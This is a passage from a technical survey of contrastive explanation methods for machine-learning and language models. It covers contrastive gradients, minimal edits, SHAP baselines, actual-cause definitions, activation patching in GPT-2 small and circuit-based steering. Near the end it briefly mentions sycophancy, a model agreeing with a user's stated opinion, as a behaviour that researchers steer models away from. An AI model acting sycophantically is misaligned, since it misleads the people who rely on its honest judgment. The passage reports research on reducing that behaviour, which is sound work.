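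Eberle and colleagues asked annotators to mark the words that explained why a biography described a surgeon. Annotators marked 8 words on average, but only 4 when asked why it described a surgeon rather than, say, a physician. In one biography, they no longer marked "medical degree" when the question named an alternative. However, annotators who answered different questions agreed with each other about as well as those who answered the same one. The researchers inferred that people don't necessarily explain things contrastively by default.

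*Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks* (Paranjape, Michael and colleagues, 2021) reports a pilot study in which people answered two-option questions and explained their reasoning. They weren't asked to contrast the options, but they explicitly did so in 76% of the examples from one set of questions and 64% from another. Seeing both options may have prompted this.

### The direction between two labels

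Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, looked inside a classifier for what makes it choose one output rather than another. In their example, applying for a job doesn't explain why someone was hired rather than rejected, because both outcomes require an application. They wanted to remove the information in a model's representation that, like the application, doesn't explain why one outcome occurred rather than the other.

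Let h be the classifier's final vector for a text, and let w_fact and w_foil be the weights that turn it into the logits of the two labels. Then

u = w_fact − w_foil

logit difference = u · h

C(h) = (u uᵀ / uᵀu) h

C(h) is the projection of h onto the direction u. Any part of h at right angles to u adds the same amount to both logits, so the projection removes only what can't affect the choice between these two labels.

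To score a feature, they remove it and measure the fall in

p_fact / (p_fact + p_foil)

where p is the model's probability for a label. This quantity depends only on the logit difference, so projecting onto u doesn't change it. The score is contrastive because it ignores every label except these two.

One of their models judged whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). These models are known to take shortcuts, such as answering "follows" when the first sentence contains all the main words of the second. Removing information about this overlap lowered the measure by 0.433 when the foil was "neutral" but by only 0.006 when it was "contradicts". Overlap therefore helps explain why the model answered "follows" rather than "neutral", but not why it answered "follows" rather than "contradicts".

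In another experiment, the model assigned biographies to 27 professions. Removing information about gender had its largest effect, 0.804, on the choice of "paralegal" rather than "attorney". The next largest effect was 0.225, for "professor" rather than "teacher". In the training data, 9% of the paralegals were men, compared with 62% of the attorneys.

These experiments intervene on the model, so they are stronger evidence than a gradient. But the procedure removes only what a linear classifier can detect in the final layer, so a score near zero doesn't mean the model never used the feature. Like the word scores, the procedure examines one cause at a time and doesn't look for that cause's counterpart in the foil's case.

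### Editing the prompt until the foil wins

Another way to answer a contrastive question is to change the input until the model outputs the foil. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) automated this in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*. In their main example, a model reads a letter to Ann and is asked how she and her children will travel. It answers "by train". To explain why it didn't answer "on foot", MiCE changes "meet you at the train station" to "meet you at your home on foot", and the answer changes.

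MiCE uses a second language model as an editor, which Ross and colleagues trained to fill in gaps in a text so that the text fits a given label. To explain an output, MiCE blanks out the words with the largest gradients, has the editor fill the gaps with the foil as the label, and checks whether the model being explained now outputs the foil. It searches for the smallest share of words it can blank out and still get the foil.

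| Task | Edits that produced the foil | Average size of edit, as a share of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film review | 100% | 17% |
| Topic of a newsgroup post | 99% | 26% |
| Reading comprehension | 92% | 33% |

A successful edit comes closer to meeting the difference condition than a word score does, because it supplies a second case in which the foil happens and the unedited words stay the same. The changed words then give the two values in Miller's form of answer, ⟨X = x, X = y⟩.

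The edit can still include changes that did not help change the output. In the letter, MiCE also turned "Our town is small" into "Our house is small", which has no obvious bearing on how Ann travels. A third of a text is also a lot to change in an edit described as minimal. Undoing the changes one at a time could show which ones mattered, but the results would be misleading if two changes were each enough alone to change the output.

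### Applications to current models

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used logit differences to investigate why newer models fail on standard benchmarks. They studied Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Prompts in one benchmark averaged more than 12,000 tokens. The fact was the first wrong token a model wrote, and the foil was an alternative to that token. They accepted a foil only if swapping it in led to a correct answer and the wrong token's logit was more than one higher than the foil's.

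Only 17% of failures in agentic tasks had such a foil, compared with about 20% each in instruction following and coding, and 41% in mathematics. A wrong answer may have several plausible foils or none, and some mistakes build up over many steps. Yin and Neubig could take their foils from ready-made sentence pairs, but someone investigating a real failure has to find a foil first.

The scores were often informative when there was a clear foil. In one case the prompt told the model not to use any commas, and the smallest Qwen3 model used one anyway. The word "commas" should have counted heavily against using one, as it did in a larger Qwen3 model, but in the smallest model it didn't. The absence of this effect explains the error, and comparing the two models provides a reason for citing that absence, which Lipton's account did not.

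Word scores alone seemed to explain most of the usable failures in every benchmark except mathematics, where many remained unexplained. For example, the smallest model wrote 0 instead of 1 as the next digit of 1.0175²⁰ ≈ 1.4, and the scores did not show why. Two of the researchers judged these cases by reading the scores, which leaves room for wishful interpretation. But in a more direct check, masking the highest-scoring words, about two on average, was enough to stop the model from making the error. The method therefore extends to newer models and longer prompts, but only for the minority of failures that can be traced to one token.

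### Foils hidden in the baseline

An attribution can contain a foil even if nobody names one. Suppose we score words by their effect on the log-probability of the output instead of its logit. If p_j is the probability of token j, the softmax formula gives

∇ log p_t = Σ_j p_j ∇(q_t − q_j)

This is an average of the contrastive gradients for every possible foil, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. In the invented network, the logits of "John" and "the" were 3 and 2, so "John" would get e ≈ 2.7 times as much weight as "the". The average would therefore mostly explain why the output wasn't "John", even if the reader wanted to know why it wasn't "the".

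Other methods compare the input with a second input, called a baseline. Integrated gradients, a widely used method, moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the real input x and averages the gradient of the model's score F along the way:

score_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∇_i F(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), so they answer a version of Miller's question about two situations, in which the second situation is the baseline. *DeltaTrace* (2026), a recent method for reasoning models, also divides up the difference between two runs. Its baseline replaces the chosen prompt tokens with the end-of-text token. Few readers who ask why a model gave an answer have that comparison in mind.

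SHAP, another popular method, has a baseline in its reference data. It treats the features of an input as players in a game and averages each one's contribution over every order in which they could join:

φ_i = (1/N!) Σ_π [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here N is the number of features, π is an ordering of them, S is the set of features that come before i in that ordering, and v(S) is the average prediction when the features in S have their real values and the others take values from the reference data. The scores add up to the prediction f(x) minus the average prediction. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) therefore interprets SHAP as explaining why the prediction was f(x) rather than the average, a foil that may not match any real case.

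An invented example shows what can go wrong. A bank scores loan applicants by adding their income in thousands to five times their years in their current job, and accepts anyone who scores at least 80. An applicant with an income of 40 and four years in the job scores 60, so the bank rejects them. For a weighted sum like this, SHAP and integrated gradients both multiply each feature's weight by the feature's difference from its reference value.

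| Reference | Income | Years in job | Score | Contribution of income | Contribution of years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 30 | 8 | 70 | +10 | −20 |
| Average accepted applicant | 70 | 4 | 90 | −30 | 0 |

If the bank uses the first reference, the applicant learns that income helped and a short time in the job hurt. But rejected applicants probably want to know how they differ from people the bank accepted, and in that comparison income accounts for the whole gap. Both sets of scores are correct, but the applicant has misread the first set as a comparison with accepted applicants.

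*The Explanation Game* (2019) warns that a feature's score can change sign in this way, and recommends choosing the contrastive question before the reference data. Even "accepted applicants" may be too broad a reference group. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) says that people usually want to know how they differ from similar applicants who succeeded, and the average successful applicant may be nothing like them. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) likewise treats different reference distributions as correct for different questions. This advice helps only if someone knows the question, and according to *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019), sometimes no baseline is clearly better than another.

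The comparison cases may also be impossible. Kumar and colleagues describe a model whose third feature is always the product of the first two. When SHAP replaces only the third, it evaluates the model on inputs that can't occur and weren't in its training data.

With a single baseline, these methods automatically satisfy part of the difference condition, because a feature with the same value in both inputs scores zero, as the years in the job do in the second row of the table. A contrastive gradient doesn't guarantee this, because it doesn't involve a second case. But the baseline helps only if it is the case the reader has in mind.

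### Comparing two prompts inside the model

Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, cites van Fraassen and Lipton for the idea that the foil determines the explanation, and applies it to a model's internal states. The method builds on the logit lens, which multiplies a vector from an intermediate layer by the matrix W_U that normally produces the final logits, to see which tokens the vector favours. At intermediate layers the result is often a list of common words such as "not" and "more", whatever the prompt. Tuomi therefore runs two similar prompts, subtracts one vector from the other and applies the lens to the difference:

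Δlogits = (h₁ − h₂) W_Uᵀ

Jacovi and colleagues compare two outputs for one text. This method instead compares two prompts and lists the tokens that distinguish them, which addresses Miller's other question, "why P here but Q there?"

The model Phi-2 continues "The hot dog was" with "too spicy for the child" and "The cold dog was" with "shivering in the snow". Subtracting the second prompt's vector from the first's gives words such as "delicious" and "flavor", while the reverse subtraction gives "grooming" and "Paw".

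However, the prompts differ in more than one respect. Tuomi built separate directions for being edible, being a pet and being hot, and found that the difference between the prompts at layer 20 included all three. Tuomi then moved the model's state for the cold-dog prompt towards its state for the hot-dog prompt along each direction, and measured food words' share of the combined probability of food and animal words.

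| Change to the state for "The cold dog was" | Share going to food words |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00 |
| More edible | 0.03 |
| Less like a pet | 0.01 |
| Hotter | 0.00 |
| More edible and less like a pet | 0.98 |

Heat is a difference between the two prompts, with nothing corresponding to it for the cold dog, but it had no effect on the choice between food and animal words. It therefore fails the difference condition, which requires the difference to be a cause. Edibility and not being a pet had almost no effect separately but a large effect together, like the stinger and wings of Miller's bee. The projection alone could not have shown any of this, and Tuomi describes it as exploratory rather than causal.

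The particular words it produces are also unreliable. Tuomi compared five small Pythia models that differed only in their random starting weights, using four pairs of prompts. On average, the tokens shared by two models' top-ten lists made up 8% of the distinct tokens across the two lists, or one or two tokens. Yet in all 20 combinations of model and prompt pair, the difference favoured words chosen in advance for the right concept over words for its opposite. For a contrast between French and Japanese, the top tokens included "Québec" in one model and "Belgium" in another. We can reasonably say that all five models distinguished the two nationalities, but not that "Québec" was part of the reason.

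## Input attributions as claims about actual causes

Urbaniak and colleagues use an example to show how an attribution method can pick out the wrong cause. A bank checks an applicant's credit only if the applicant is a man, and it rejects everyone else. Alice has bad credit, but the bank rejects her loan application because she is a woman. Her credit plays no part in the decision, because the bank never checks it.

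The bank's policy has three equations:

check = man

failed check = check ∧ bad credit

loan = man ∧ ¬(failed check)

| Change | Failed check? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Rejected |
| Alice is a man | Yes | Rejected |
| Alice has good credit | No | Rejected |
| Alice is a man, and we hold "failed check" at "no" | No | Granted |
| Alice has good credit, and we hold "failed check" at "no" | No | Rejected |
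| Alice is a man with good credit | No | Granted |

Neither Alice's gender nor her credit alone passes the but-for test. If she were a man, she would have failed the credit check, and if she had good credit, the bank would still have refused her because she is a woman. But she did not actually fail a check. If we hold that fixed and change only her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender is an actual cause. Her credit is not, because the bank does not lend to women, whatever we hold fixed. Changing both gender and credit also gets her the loan, but AC3 excludes the pair because gender alone is enough.

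### Two banks that make the same decisions

SHAP needs reference data. Suppose half of all applicants are men, half have good credit, and the two are unrelated, so the bank approves a quarter of applicants. Learning that Alice is a woman lowers her chance of approval from 1/4 to 0, and learning about her credit afterwards changes nothing. If we learn about her credit first, it accounts for the whole drop instead. SHAP averages over the two orders, so gender and credit each get a score of −1/8.

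Urbaniak and colleagues also describe a probabilistic version. The bank checks the credit of 20% of women and 90% of men, rejects anyone it doesn't check, and sometimes overrides the result of a check. Here SHAP assigns more responsibility for Alice's rejection to her credit (0.174) than to her gender (0.107).

They attribute this partly to SHAP's reliance on correlations, but that can't be the whole reason, since gender and credit are uncorrelated in their model. Their better explanation is that SHAP ignores which route led to the decision. In the original story, the bank approves exactly the men with good credit. A second bank could check everyone's credit first and consider gender only if the credit was good. It would make the same decisions, but it would have rejected Alice for her credit. Any method that uses only the inputs and decisions must give the same scores for both banks, so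 it can't be right about both.

### When the inputs are the only variables

Suppose a causal model contains only the inputs and the output, and no input affects another. Changing some inputs then leaves the others at their actual values, so holding those others fixed as a witness makes no difference. AC2 therefore requires only that some change to the candidate inputs would alter the output, and AC3 requires that we can't drop any input from the set. So under the modified definition, the actual causes are the minimal sets of inputs whose change can alter the output, and a single input is a cause only if it passes the but-for test.

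If we leave the credit check out of Alice's story, the only such set is the pair of gender and credit. Each is part of the cause, so the Halpern–Pearl definition matches SHAP's even split. The definition identified gender as the cause because of the extra variable for the check.

In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) use formal logic to define the same minimal sets, which they call contrastive explanations. They use these sets to answer "why not?" questions in which the foil is any other output. If a classifier has only two outputs, there is only one foil, so each set is both a cause of the output and an explanation of why the classifier didn't give the other one. A minimal MiCE edit would also be an actual cause in this sense.

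Their answer to a "why?" question is a minimal set of input values that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are. One of their examples is a classifier that predicts whether a user will read or skip a text. The user skips anything long, reads anything short that starts a new thread, and reads a short follow-up only if the author is known. Suppose the user is at work and sees a short text that starts a new thread and is by a known author. The classifier predicts "read".

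| Minimal changes that alter the prediction | Minimal sets of values that guarantee it |
|---|---|
| Make the text long | Short, new thread |
| Make it a follow-up by an unknown author | Short, known author |

(Ignatiev and colleagues say that "short, new thread" is the only sufficient set, but under their own rules the user reads every short text by a known author.)

They prove that each list determines the other. Every sufficient set contains at least one input from each minimal change, and no more inputs than it needs to do this. If a set of fixed values included no input from some minimal change, we could still make that change, so the fixed values would not guarantee the output. Conversely, if the fixed values do not guarantee the output, some change to the other inputs alters it, and that change contains a minimal change that shares no input with the set. The same relation holds with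 the two lists exchanged.

The two kinds of answer are still easy to confuse. The sufficient set "short, new thread" includes the thread feature, but changing the text to a follow-up would not change the prediction as long as the author is known.

The assumption of independent inputs suits the words of a prompt, because changing one word doesn't change the rest. In the sentence about the store, replacing the second "John" with "Mary" would usually change GPT-2 small's output to "John", so the second "John" is a but-for cause of the output "Mary". However, AC2 requires only that some alternative value would change the output, and each token has about 50,000 alternatives. Some replacement for "store" or "drink" would probably change it too. The definition may therefore count most of the prompt as causes unless we restrict which replacements to consider.

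### When inputs affect one another

Facts about people often depend on each other. Strobel and colleagues combine a neural network with a structural causal model of its inputs, which are all yes-or-no features. In their example, a network estimates the risk that a loan applicant will default. The applicant has a high income, high expenses, negative cashflow, no guarantor and no unsecured exposure. The network estimates the risk at 0.66, and the bank counts 0.5 or more as high.

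Lowering the applicant's expenses reduces the risk to 0.41, so high expenses are a but-for cause. Improving cashflow alone does not bring the risk below 0.5, because the equations then give the applicant unsecured exposure, which keeps the risk high. If we improve cashflow while holding exposure at its actual value, the risk falls below 0.5, so negative cashflow is also a cause. Better cashflow has the odd effect of creating unsecured exposure because the example represents unexplained factors as switches that can reverse an equation's result.

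Dependencies can also make causes smaller. A second applicant has a guarantor, unsecured exposure and high expenses but not a high income. If we treat the features as independent, no single change makes this applicant low-risk, and every cause is a pair of feature values. If we include the equations, the lack of a high income is a cause by itself, because changing it also changes the applicant's expenses.

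The algorithm finds every minimal cause as follows:

1. It takes candidate sets in order of size, starting with single features, and skips any set that contains a cause it has already found.
2. It switches the candidate features to their opposite values. Each remaining feature can either follow its equation or stay at its actual value, and the algorithm leaves these choices open at first.
3. It calculates a range that must contain the network's output however we make those choices. To do this, it passes a lower and an upper limit for each feature through the equations and then through the layers of the network.
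4. If the decision stays the same across the whole range, the algorithm discards these cases. If the decision changes across the whole range, the candidate is a cause. Otherwise, the algorithm picks one undecided feature, splits the problem into two cases and returns to step 3 for each.
5. After finding a witness, it continues until it has found the smallest one.

For the first applicant's income, the initial risk range is 0.08 to 1.00, which doesn't show whether high income is a cause. After the algorithm splits on cashflow and then on expenses, the risk is at least 0.5 in all four cases. These four cases cover all 16 possible witnesses, so high income is not a cause by itself.

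In the worst case, this procedure examines more cases than trying every possibility would, so it saves time only when a range settles many cases at once. With a limit of 180 seconds, it finished every test with up to 28 features, whereas trying every possibility worked only up to 20. A third of the tests timed out at 30 features, and all did at 34. Network size mattered much less. In tests with ten features, going from 96 to 8,160 hidden units barely changed the running time.

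Of the 115 tests that finished, 68.7% had more than one minimal cause, 13.0% had exactly one, and 18.3% had none. Some had none because no change to the inputs moved the output more than 0.3 from its actual value, which these tests required for the outcome to count as different. The 115 tests had 10,885 minimal causes in total, an average of about 95 per test. A method that returns one cause will therefore usually leave out others, but a complete list may be too long to use without a foil to narrow it down.

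### Are the extra causes spurious?

Strobel and colleagues also applied their algorithm to the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, the largest food-assistance programme in the United States. They trained a network to predict whether a review of a household's case would find an error. The network was right 63% of the time, compared with 60% for always giving the more common answer, but its outputs still have causes that the algorithm can look for.

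The network has 20 inputs. Ten are basic facts, such as whether a household has a disabled member. Federal regulations define the other ten, such as whether the household has an elderly or disabled member, in terms of these basic facts. The households that the network flagged in the test data had only 11 combinations of input values. The researchers looked for causes in all 11, first using the regulations and then treating the 20 inputs as independent.

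The median number of causes was 23 with the regulations and 50 without them. Of the 1,118 causes found without the regulations, only 166 exactly matched a cause found with them. The researchers called 167 of the 1,118 (14.9%) spurious, because changing those inputs no longer altered the decision once they recalculated the ten defined inputs. They warn that a more complete model or a better predictor could give a different figure.

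The word "spurious" is a problem because these sets still meet AC2. If changing some inputs alters the output while all the others keep their actual values, the changed inputs meet AC2 even when the inputs depend on one another, since we can choose all the others as the witness. A cause found by assuming independence can therefore fail only AC3, when a smaller set would have been enough. By the researchers' test, the negative cashflow in their own loan example would be spurious, because it makes a difference only if we hold exposure fixed. The 14.9% is the share of changes that have no effect unless we hold some of the defined inputs fixed.

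There is still good reason to distrust such changes, because a household can't have a disabled member without having an elderly or disabled member. But the verdict about Alice also relies on an impossible case, in which the bank checks a man with bad credit and he doesn't fail. One could reply that a credit check can go wrong, whereas a household with a disabled member has an elderly or disabled member by definition. Halpern and Pearl defended their verdict about the railway tracks in a similar way. This reply seems right, but AC2 doesn't include the distinction, so whoever builds the model has to decide which variables may serve as witnesses.

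### Averaging over witnesses

Urbaniak and colleagues call their method of averaging over witnesses Probabilistic Causal Impact. It scores an input through simulated trials, each of which randomly selects the chance factors, a witness, and a set of inputs that includes the one of interest. The method then runs the causal model twice with the witness held fixed, once with the selected inputs at their actual values and once with alternatives. An input scores highly if the outcome tends to persist in the first run and change in the second.

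In the version of Alice's story that involves chance, her gender scores 0.263 and her credit 0.199. If the method never holds the failed check fixed, her credit scores higher than her gender, 0.240 to 0.210. Her credit deserves some responsibility in this version of the story because the bank may have checked it.

The size of the gap depends on how the analyst sets up the trials. Here, the selected set is equally likely to be gender, credit or both, and about nine-tenths of the credit score comes from trials that change both. If we changed only one input at a time, the score for gender would be about four times the score for credit, instead of 1.3 times. In the original story, where the bank certainly never checked Alice's credit, the score for credit would still be two-thirds of the score for gender if the three sets were equally likely.

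This is consistent with the proof that the method agrees with Halpern's definition, because the proof is about sets of inputs. A set has a positive score exactly when it meets AC1 and AC2, under three main conditions. Every permitted combination of candidate causes and witnesses must have some chance of being selected, every alternative value must also have some chance, and no candidate may be a function of the others. The last condition would rule out using all 20 inputs in the benefits study as candidates. To satisfy AC3, the analyst must also discard any set that contains a smaller set with a positive score. The remaining sets with positive scores are exactly the actual causes among the candidates. For Alice, this step discards the pair and keeps gender. The score for a single input averages over every set that contains it, including those this step would discard, so an input can have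 a positive score without being part of any cause.

Ranking sets by their scores can also miss causes when we don't know exactly what happened. Suppose we know that a forest burned, but not whether there was lightning, a dropped match or both. If both occurred, the pair is the cause. But if the trials favour smaller sets, as one of the theorems about minimal causes requires, a single event always scores higher than the pair.

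In return, the method can handle larger models. On a family of test problems with a 60-minute limit, exact search timed out at about 17 variables. Sampling reached between 73 and 145 variables, depending on the settings. It identified the causes correctly more than 85% of the time up to about 60 variables.

### Responsibility as an attribution score

Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues tested attribution methods on models that predict whether a logical formula is true, given which of its variables are true. The inputs are independent, and the correct attributions can be calculated. The correct score for a variable is its degree of responsibility, which for independent yes-or-no inputs is 1 divided by the size of the smallest cause that includes the variable.

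The next table compares this measure with SHAP for the formula A ∨ B, taking all four combinations of values as equally common.

| A | B | Responsibility of A | Responsibility of B | SHAP score of A | SHAP score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 1/2 | 1/2 | +0.125 | +0.125 |
| True | False | 1 | 0 | +0.375 | −0.125 |
| False | False | 1 | 1 | −0.375 | −0.375 |

In the second row, B isn't part of any cause, because the formula is true whether or not B is. SHAP still gives B a negative score, because the formula is true less often than average when B is false. Someone who ignored the minus sign would think B was as important as in the first row, where it is part of the cause.

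The researchers generated many random formulas and measured how accurately each method picked out the most responsible variables. These are some of their results for non-monotonic formulas, in which making a variable true can push the result either way, depending on the others:

| Method | 3 variables | 10 variables |
|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 75% | 38% |
| Shapley values | 40% | 15% |
| Saliency (gradients) | 23% | 24% |
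| KernelSHAP | 3% | 0.4% |
| Gradient × input | 0.2% | 0% |

The last row is unsurprising. If a model represents "false" as 0, gradient × input gives every false variable a score of 0, even when both variables in A ∨ B are false and each is a but-for cause. The researchers designed B-ReX to estimate responsibility, so the comparison favours it. SHAP's scores can still be correct as comparisons with an average output, but the results are good evidence against using them to rank actual causes. B-ReX is also unreliable for ranking actual causes on longer formulas.

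Studies can count differently when they calculate degrees of responsibility, so comparing their results requires checking how each one counts. Strobel and colleagues use Chockler and Halpern's formula, 1/(k + 1), but define k as the number of variables that the smallest witness holds fixed. The witness for Alice's gender contains one variable, so they give her gender a degree of 1/2. Chockler and Halpern count only variables whose values are changed, and this one keeps its actual value, so the degree under their definition is 1.

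### Who supplies the causal model?

Strobel and colleagues assume that a correct causal model of the inputs is already available, either from expert knowledge or learned from data. Urbaniak and colleagues make a similar assumption and point out that many mechanisms can fit the same data equally well. The benefits study had an unusually good source for its causal model, because regulations define half of its inputs. The model still leaves out deductions and state waivers, and no regulation specifies how a person's income affects their expenses.

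Whether we need a model of how the inputs affect one another depends on what we want to explain. If we ask how a network's output depended on its inputs, the network's own equations are enough. We can treat the inputs as independent because the network accepts any combination of them. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues describe independence as an approximation for tables of data, but for this question it is exact. If we ask what in an applicant's life led to the output, we also need equations for how the facts of that life affect one another, and the answer is only as reliable as those equations. Applicants who want to know what to change are usually asking this second question.

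The cause of Alice's outcome is harder to identify if a network makes the decision. Suppose someone trains a network to predict the bank's decisions from gender and credit. The bank that skips the credit check for women and the bank that checks everybody's credit first would produce the same training data. The network might have learned something like either procedure, or neither. To find out whether it used Alice's credit, we would have to intervene on its internal activations.

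## The contrasts built into circuit experiments

An experimenter who intervenes on a network's activations has to choose what to compare, and activation patching involves two such choices. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" compares the output with a foil token within a single run, so it addresses why GPT-2 small output "Mary" rather than "John". The altered prompt adds a second situation, so it addresses Miller's other question, why the model output one thing for one prompt and something else for the other.

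### A foil token and a second prompt

For a head that writes to the final position, one formula contains both contrasts. M(a) and M(a′) are the head's outputs on the two prompts, and w_Mary and w_John are the weights that turn the model's final vector into the two logits. If we ignore rescaling and the responses of later components, the noising effect is

effect = [M(a) − M(a′)] · [w_Mary − w_John]

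The effect is zero if the head's output is the same on both prompts, or if the difference in output changes both names' logits equally. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* recommends the logit difference partly because it screens out a head that raises the logit of every name. The altered prompt screens out components that respond alike to both prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can find components that deal with the two people, but not components that prepare the model to name a country.

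In the invented network with heads A, B and G, suppose A is active on both prompts, but G is active only on the original one. We patch each head's activation from the altered prompt into the original run.

| Head patched | Change in its activation | Effect on "Mary" minus "John" | Effect on "Mary" minus "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 0 | 0 |
| G | 1 to 0 | 0 | 4 |

Head A supplies three of the points for "Mary", but no foil token can reveal that with these prompts. Whether G appears depends on the foil token.

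Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, make the foil part of their definition of a circuit. They say that a component belongs to the circuit distinguishing one answer from another if it responds differently to the two answer tokens. Under this definition, a circuit for recalling capitals isn't fully specified until someone names two answers. For example, they run a model on "Paris" and "Rome" alone and find the direction that separates them. They then run it on prompts about France and Italy, and measure how much each component's output changes along that direction between the two. The score has the same form as the formula above, but they calculate it without intervening on the model.

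The foil token is often the right answer to the altered prompt, but it doesn't have to be. Some experimenters measure the probability of the right answer instead of a logit difference, which makes every other token part of the foil. This can hide components that work against the right answer. When *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* used altered prompts with three unrelated names, the original answer's probability was only 0.0005 before patching. Patching a head could hardly lower it further, so this measure missed both negative name mover heads, which the logit difference did find.

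### Altered prompts for the store sentence

Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to alter a sentence like the one about the store. The table adapts their list to that sentence, in which the names are Mary, John and John, and the right answer is "Mary".

| Alteration | Names in order | Right answer | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the roles | Mary, John, Mary | John | The whole first clause, and the fact that a name repeats |
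| Exchange the names throughout | John, Mary, Mary | John | The two names, and the positions of the repeated name |
| Use new names in the same pattern | Alice, Bob, Bob | Alice | The pattern of repetition |
| Change only the last name | Mary, John, Alice | None | The whole first clause |
| Use three unrelated names | Alice, Bob, Carol | None | The grammar |

Reversing the roles leaves the text before the third name unchanged. In GPT-2 small, the activations at each token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so all activations before the third name are identical on the two prompts. The previous token heads act at those earlier positions, so patching their output between these prompts can't have any effect, even though the induction heads rely on it. Reversing the roles also can't reveal a head that signals only that some name has occurred twice, because a name occurs twice in both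 prompts.

Reversing the names' roles can reveal heads whose output depends on which name repeats, but it reveals some better than others. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* reports a denoising test of each head on 500 prompts. The test counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. With the roles reversed and the logit difference as the measure, it detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. When the researchers instead changed the two names in the first clause to random ones, almost every version of the test detected all three name movers.

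This is probably because the altered prompt limits what denoising can restore. If "Mary" is still in the prompt, the S-inhibition heads can bring back the original answer by redirecting the name movers' attention to it. In the tests with reversed roles, restoring the S-inhibition heads' activations recovered the entire logit difference. Redirecting attention can't bring back a name that is no longer in the prompt, so in that case only a component that already carries the name, such as a name mover, can restore it.

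Using three unrelated names, as Wang and colleagues did for their ablations, can reveal the heads that detect the repetition. But the sentence still needs a name at the end, so this design can't reveal a head that only detects that need, as G might. It also changes several things at once, which makes it hard to tell what a head is responding to. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes for exploring a model and a wide range of changes for confirming a proposed circuit. Another advantage of small changes is that noising and denoising rank components more similarly when the prompts are more alike.

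Some researchers add random noise to the vectors for important words instead of writing a second prompt. The noised prompt has no definite answer, and the model may not work normally on it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* added noise to the repeated name, and the name movers' attention to the right name fell from 0.58 to 0.26, with 0.21 going to the wrong one. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered only 49% of the logit difference. By some measures, duplicate token head 0.10 seemed to make the model worse at the task, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. To explain why the model output "Mary" on the original prompt but not on the noised one, we need to know what it was doing on the noised one, and the noise makes that unclear.

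### Year endings in the greater-than task

GPT-2 small can also complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any number above 32 is a sensible answer. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) adopts the usual measure, the total probability of later years minus the total probability of earlier ones, so the foil is a whole group of tokens.

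*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), the original study of this task, used altered prompts with a starting year ending in 01. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, tested how much this choice matters by comparing which heads were important on ordinary prompts and on altered prompts with years ending in 01 or 00. The heads that were important on the ordinary prompts were also important on the 01 prompts, but the heads known for this task became less important on the 00 prompts. They explain that a model given 01 still has to compare years, because it has to rule out 00. They conclude that patching is fragile because its results depend on the researcher's choice of template.

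This evidence is weaker than it looks because it rests on comparing importance scores, without repeating the patching. A head can be equally important on two prompts and still write something different on each. After 1732 it might favour 33 and above, and after 1701 it might favour 02 and above. Patching would detect that difference because it replaces what the head writes. Miller's conditions also require only that a cause have different values in the two situations, not that it be absent from one. The result does show that the two year endings suit different questions. With 01, we can ask why the model favours one range of years rather than another, and with 00, why it has to exclude any years at all.

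A model may also fail to give the correct answer to an altered prompt. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* describes sentences saying that something "ended in" one year and "started in" another. The second year should now be earlier than the first, but GPT-2 small still favours later years and uses much the same circuit. Interfering with the circuit improves its answers. An experimenter who used these sentences as a contrast, assuming that the model favours earlier years, would be comparing two cases of the same behaviour.

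### Changing only the contrast prompts

Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, tested the effect of the contrast more directly. Their aim was to steer models away from behaviours such as toxic language and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with the user's stated opinion. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features that people can often interpret. They drew an edge between features in two layers if both were active on the same prompt and pointed in sufficiently similar directions. They then scored each edge by how much more often it appeared on prompts that showed the behaviour:

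score = P(edge | target prompts) − P(edge | contrast prompts)

The highest-scoring edges formed the circuit, and averaging the directions of its features gave a steering vector for each layer. In one experiment on Gemma-2-2B, the target prompts stayed the same and only the contrast prompts changed. In the table, edge overlap is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges across both. Vector similarity is the cosine between the steering vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction.

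| Behaviour | Contrast prompts | Edge overlap with original | Vector similarity | Reduction in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.167 |
| Toxicity | New sample of the same kind | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.191 |
| Toxicity | Wikipedia text | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.170 |
| Toxicity | General web text | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.118 |
| Sycophancy | Original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.070 |
| Sycophancy | New sample of the same kind | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.014 |
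| Sycophancy | Wikipedia text | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.000 |
| Sycophancy | General web text | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.000 |

For toxicity, the circuit built with general web text shared almost no edges with the original, but its steering vectors were fairly similar and still reduced toxic language. Different features can have similar average directions, so a circuit's edges can change much more than its steering vectors.

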